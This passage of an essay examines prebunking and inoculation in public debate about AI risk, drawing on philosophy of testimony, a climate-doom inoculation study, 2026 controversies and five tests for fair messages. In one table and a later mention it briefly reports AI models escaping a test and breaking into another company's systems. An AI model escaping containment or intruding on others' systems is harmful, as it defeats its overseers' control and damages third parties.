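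Butzer accepts that the tactic persuades people but denies that the warning gives them any good reason to ignore what comes later. When the speaker mentions the researcher, the listener learns that someone who may be well informed disagrees, and should immediately become less sure. Similarly, if a stranger tells you that it is two o'clock and adds that others may tell you it is four, you have a reason to check a clock.

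According to Butzer, the warning seems to work only when people already have good reason to trust the speaker more than the critics. If a professor of constitutional law warns you about what people will say of a court decision, you can reasonably discount the opinions you hear in a bar, but not those of an equally eminent professor. Thomas Kelly, another critic, imagines two experts who each warn against the other, with a coin toss deciding which one you meet first. It would be irrational to end up believing whichever expert you happened to meet first. Begby agrees about that case but replies that the warning can matter when you know the first speaker is reliable and know nothing about the second.

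In the made-up example, the dispute depends on whether the listener has any evidence that the researcher ignores the facts. If the speaker can point to a record of false alarms, staying near 80% may be reasonable. If the speaker only asserts that the researcher ignores the facts, the listener has been given an unsupported reason to ignore evidence. Butzer's two professors also resemble the experts on AI risk. A campaign that says "other experts will disagree, but ignore them" tells its audience that the experts are divided.

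### Echo chambers

When a whole community accepts warnings of this kind, it becomes what Nguyen calls an echo chamber in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*. Its members hear other views but have learned to distrust anyone who holds them, so outside evidence may strengthen their beliefs. People in an epistemic bubble, by contrast, don't hear other views, and hearing them may be enough to change their minds.

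Nguyen's example is Pizzagate, a conspiracy theory that a child sex trafficking ring operated out of a Washington pizza restaurant. A believer named Edgar Welch went there with an assault rifle, found no captive children and surrendered to the police. Members of the online forum where Welch had read about the theory decided that he was a paid actor and took this as further proof of the conspiracy.

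Nguyen adds that a leader who predicts criticism gains trust when the criticism comes. That trust is undeserved, because people can expect critics on a disputed subject whether they are right or wrong. A correct prediction of criticism therefore gives little reason to think the leader is right.

Nguyen thinks the reasoning of people in an echo chamber is surprisingly close to rational, given whom they trust. Begby, in *From Belief Polarization to Echo Chambers*, likewise argues that polarization need not come from individual irrationality. A general lesson in critical thinking may therefore not protect people who have already learned to distrust reliable sources.

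### When a warning is ordinary testimony

It can still be right to warn people about bad arguments. Nobody can check everything, so everyone depends on others to say which sources deserve attention. Nguyen points out that an opponent of the Nazis in 1930s Germany would have been right to distrust most of the people around them. Distrust becomes a problem when it extends to all outsiders, regardless of their records. Begby also defends some uses of evidential preemption, because it can guide people with limited time and knowledge through complicated evidence.

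A doctor might tell new parents, "You'll probably read that this vaccine causes autism. Researchers have looked for a link in very large studies and haven't found one." The doctor has made a claim, given the reason for it and left the parents free to look up the studies. This is ordinary testimony, and giving it early does not make it worse. Begby notes that the dishonest version can also come after the opposing claim, as when someone dismisses a critic with "Well, he would say that, wouldn't he?", so a debunk can manipulate people in the same way as a prebunk.

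An inoculation that soundly refutes an argument in advance is easier to defend than a warning that the argument is coming, though campaigners may be tempted to give only the warning because it takes less work.

### An inoculation against "climate doom"

The experiment most relevant to AI warnings is about climate change. Earlier climate studies had protected warnings from people who dismissed them, but in *Psychological inoculation against climate doom*, O'Boyle, Shores and van der Linden (2026) tried to help people resist warnings that go too far. They define climate doom as extreme portrayals of climate change that emphasise its threat, and worry that it leaves people feeling hopeless or manipulated.

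The researchers randomly assigned 521 British adults to two groups. The 257 in the inoculation group watched a short video that warned them about emotional manipulation in headlines and gave mild examples, such as using a sad child to lure people into watching a video. They then saw climate examples, such as replacing "climate crisis" with "climate apocalypse", with a note on how the new wording might make them feel. The other 264 watched a video about drawing.

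Everyone then scrolled through a simulated social media feed with four doom headlines, four standard climate headlines and four on other subjects. Afterwards, they rated how manipulative each climate headline was (1 to 7) and how often they intended to act to reduce their carbon emissions (1 to 5).

| Average rating | Control | Inoculated |
|---|---|---|
| Doom headlines, manipulativeness | 4.40 | 5.34 |
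| Doom headlines, left-leaning participants | 3.99 | 5.18 |
| Doom headlines, right-leaning participants | 4.75 | 5.71 |
| Standard headlines, manipulativeness | 3.31 | 3.33 |
| Standard headlines, left-leaning participants | 2.71 | 2.72 |
| Standard headlines, right-leaning participants | 4.00 | 4.07 |
| Intentions to reduce emissions | 3.28 | 3.32 |

The inoculation made doom headlines seem almost a point more manipulative and did not change ratings of standard headlines. The gap between the two kinds of headline widened, with an effect size of 0.68, which is large for this research. The study did not detect a difference in the effect by political leaning, but only 101 participants were right-leaning, so it could easily have missed a moderate one.

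Inoculated people also disliked doom headlines more often (1.08 times per person, against 0.61), flagged them more often (0.23 against 0.06) and shared them less (0.18 against 0.32). These results are more encouraging than those of Wang and colleagues, who found little effect in a similar feed. But two-thirds of this feed was about the climate, and participants saw it straight after the lesson.

O'Boyle and colleagues also suggest that doom messages may reduce people's willingness to act, because people's intentions to act were 0.13 lower for each extra point of manipulation they perceived in the doom headlines. If perceiving manipulation lowered intentions, the inoculation, which raised perceived manipulation by 0.94 points, should have lowered them by about 0.12. Intentions were instead 0.04 higher among inoculated people, with a plausible range of roughly −0.07 to 0.15. Either the inoculation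 had some other benefit that cancelled the harm or, more simply, people who care less about the climate both do less and find the headlines more manipulative.

### Why "doom" does not mean "false"

Participants rated how manipulative the headlines were, but the researchers did not ask them whether the headlines were true. Such ratings depend a good deal on the reader. In the control group, right-leaning people found standard climate headlines about as manipulative (4.00) as left-leaning people found the doom headlines (3.99).

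A company, government or campaign group could easily adapt this method for AI by swapping in phrases such as "AI apocalypse". It could then test the result and truthfully announce that viewers had become better at recognising manipulation. But as these examples show, how alarming a claim is doesn't indicate how well evidence supports it.

| | Evidence supports the claim | Evidence does not support the claim |
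|---|---|---|
| Alarming | AI models escaped from a test and broke into another company's systems. | AI will certainly kill everyone by 2030. |
| Calm | Most AI researchers in a 2024 survey thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. | AI is just software and always stays where its makers put it. |

By analogy with the climate experiment, an inoculation against doom would probably lower trust in both alarming claims, including the true one, and do nothing about the false reassurance. A campaign could also lead people to flag accurate warnings, which on most platforms sends the posts to moderators for review.

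Kovic and Rauchfleisch (2023) warn in *The ethics of fighting disinformation* that measures against disinformation can damage the democratic debate they are meant to protect. A government that inoculated its citizens against alarm about a technology it wanted to promote would be a clear example, even if everything it told them were accurate.

A partial remedy is to remind people that a persuasive style does not make a claim false. Guo and colleagues gave their participants this reminder, and belief in true claims did not fall. An AI version of the climate video could include it and also use exaggerated reassurances as examples. Researchers should then test the video on accurate but frightening headlines, which O'Boyle and colleagues' design did not separate from exaggerated ones.

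### Rival claims in 2026

People on both sides of the AI debate already tell the public in advance to discount the other side. *Who's Orchestrating The AI-Hysteria Campaign?* (Welborn, 2026), a post on the conservative site HotAir, excerpts an editorial from the site Issues & Insights. The editorial board argued that "there are no accidents" in public relations, so somebody must be behind any story that suddenly becomes popular, and concluded that the panic over AI "can't be organic".

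The argument is weak because events can also make a subject popular, and OpenAI had announced the Hugging Face break-in less than two months earlier. The editorial itself mentions a warning that Stephen Hawking gave in 2014, which is hard to explain as part of a sudden campaign. Even if somebody had organised the warnings, they could still be right, just as the warnings in charities' campaigns against smoking are.

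Some warnings are organised. In November, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building superintelligence, began an advertising campaign with the agency Don't Panic. It includes outdoor adverts in New York and a video intended for cinemas, according to *rcc's Shortform* (rcc, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. MIRI put its own name to the campaign, so there is no hidden organiser to expose.

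The poster instead complains that the video tells viewers superintelligence threatens everything they love but leaves the argument for a website. Another user, Caleb Biddulph, replied that many people respond better when the emotion comes first and the explanation later. The poster agreed that emotion was a good direction but wanted it connected to a reason. By Noggle's standard, leaving the argument for the website is poor explanation but not clearly manipulation. It would become manipulation if MIRI knew that the danger did not justify the fear, but MIRI plainly believes that it does.

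People who warn about AI claim, in turn, that doubters serve the industry. The claim has some basis. The tobacco industry promoted scientists who doubted that smoking caused cancer, and Wiblin alleges that someone is paying for automated accounts that oppose AI regulation. But most of the scepticism that Baum reviewed in 2018 appeared honest.

Some people who worry about AI risk now join the doubters in claiming that safety talk is marketing. In November 2026, the Center for AI Safety led a public statement against Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, the day before its shares went on sale. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while racing to build the technology it warns about. According to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), more than 1,000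 people signed within a week, including Nate Soares, who thinks superintelligence will kill everyone.

The same rule should apply to all these claims. A financial motive is a good reason to want independent evidence before taking someone's word, but it cannot show whether AI is dangerous, because people can be right or wrong whether or not they have something to sell.

### Steven Pinker's signature

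Steven Pinker's case shows what can go wrong when a prebunk relies on motives. Baum proposed prebunking in *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation*, using as an example Pinker's 2018 remark that he knew of no project to build AGI. Baum suggested listing the projects and perhaps also explaining why people make such claims.

Suppose that a campaign in 2018 had told people that 45 AGI projects existed, and had added that Pinker played down the danger because his books celebrate progress and he didn't want to admit that a technology could end it. That explanation of his motives is invented, but it is the kind of thing campaigners write.

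In November 2026, Pinker signed the statement against Anthropic. Anyone who had learned the fact about the 45 projects in 2018 would still have been right about it, but those who had learned the motive would have been surprised or had to invent a new one to explain his signature.

The signature does not prove that Pinker has changed his mind about superintelligence. The statement gives no probability of a catastrophe, and a person who thinks Anthropic exaggerates the danger could sign it as easily as one who thinks the company is creating it. Gary Marcus also signed, and Constantin (2026) reports in *'Not a safe AI company'* that Guillaume Verdon, who goes by Beff Jezos online and wants AI development to go faster, did too. This is only one case, and motives do sometimes explain what people say, but it shows that a person's supposed motive can be a poor predictor of what they will do next.

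A wrong prebunk may also leave people with a false belief that is hard to correct. In *October Newsletter*, Baum argues for preventing misinformation because false beliefs are so hard to correct once people hold them.

### Five tests

The theories and cases above suggest five questions to ask about a prebunk before using it:

1. **Is the target claim false on present evidence?** If the claim is a forecast or a judgement of value, a communicator can honestly refute only false certainty or false facts. Someone who fails this test by mistake may not be a manipulator in Mills's sense, because they don't know that their reasons are bad, but the audience is still misled.
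2. **Does the message state the claim fairly?** An inoculation has to use a weakened version, which makes this test tricky. A short version of an argument that opponents really make is acceptable. An argument that no opponent would recognise is not.
3. **Does the message answer the argument, and not only attack the speaker?** A speaker's record or financial interest can be mentioned, but it can't replace the answer.
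4. **Does the message disclose who made it and why?** It should still work after the audience knows, which is Breakey's sunlight test.
5. **Would contrary evidence still get a hearing?** The communicator should mention important evidence on the other side and avoid wording that turns every future objection into proof of the message.

Failing both the third and fifth tests is the most serious case, because people then have no answer to the argument and a reason never to look for one. The first two tests require some knowledge of the subject, so a campaign should ask someone who disagrees with it to apply them.

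### Four messages

Here are four invented messages, two that defend doubt about the danger and two that defend warnings about it.

A message that presents the scare as organised might read, "The panic about AI was planned. Expect more scientists to come forward with frightening stories, because that's how these campaigns work."

> "You may hear that everyone who doubts the danger of AI works for the industry. Some do, but Steven Pinker, who called human-level AI 'barely coherent' in 2018, signed a public statement attacking a leading AI company in 2026. Doubters can still be wrong, so look at their arguments. This message is from a group that opposes new AI laws."

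A "hired doubters" message might read, "Scientists will tell you the danger is exaggerated. Tobacco companies had tame scientists too. Whenever an expert reassures you about AI, remember who is paying."

> **Hawking's warning:** "You may hear that warnings about AI are just marketing by the companies that sell it. Those companies may well gain from the warnings. But Stephen Hawking, a physicist who didn't run an AI company, warned in 2014 that AI could end the human race. He may have been wrong, so look at the reasons. This message is from a group that wants stricter AI laws."

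| Test | Organised scare | Pinker's signature | Hired doubters | Hawking's warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target claim is false | Not shown | Yes | Not shown | Yes |
| Claim stated fairly | No | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Argument answered | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Source and purpose disclosed | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Contrary evidence gets a hearing | No | Yes | No | Yes |

The messages about the organised scare and the hired doubters support opposite sides but fail for the same reasons. Neither answers any argument about AI, and both lead people to treat contrary evidence as a sign that the message was right. If a scientist reports a real accident, people who believed the first message will see another step in the campaign, and if a scientist finds that a feared system is harmless, people who believed the second will ask who paid for the study. The message about hired doubters is slightly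 fairer, but only because many sceptics really do say that the danger is exaggerated.

The messages about Pinker and Hawking pass because each rebuts a claim about everyone with one clear exception. This also limits what they show. The Hawking message does not refute the weaker claim that many warnings are marketing, the Pinker message does not show that most doubters are independent, and neither shows how dangerous AI is. Campaigners may therefore find these messages disappointing, and the messages would probably persuade fewer people than the other two.

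Whether people still consider contrary evidence after reading a message depends partly on the audience, and researchers could measure it. They could give people one of the four messages or an unrelated text, then show them well-supported evidence against the message being tested. For the two messages that defend doubt, this might be an accurate report of a new incident. For the two that defend warnings, it might be a careful safety test with good results. Suppose the incident report raises estimates of the danger by 10 points after the unrelated text, 9 points after the message about Pinker and 2 points after the message about the organised scare. The message about the organised scare would then have reduced the normal response to good evidence by four-fifths, and the message about Pinker by a tenth.
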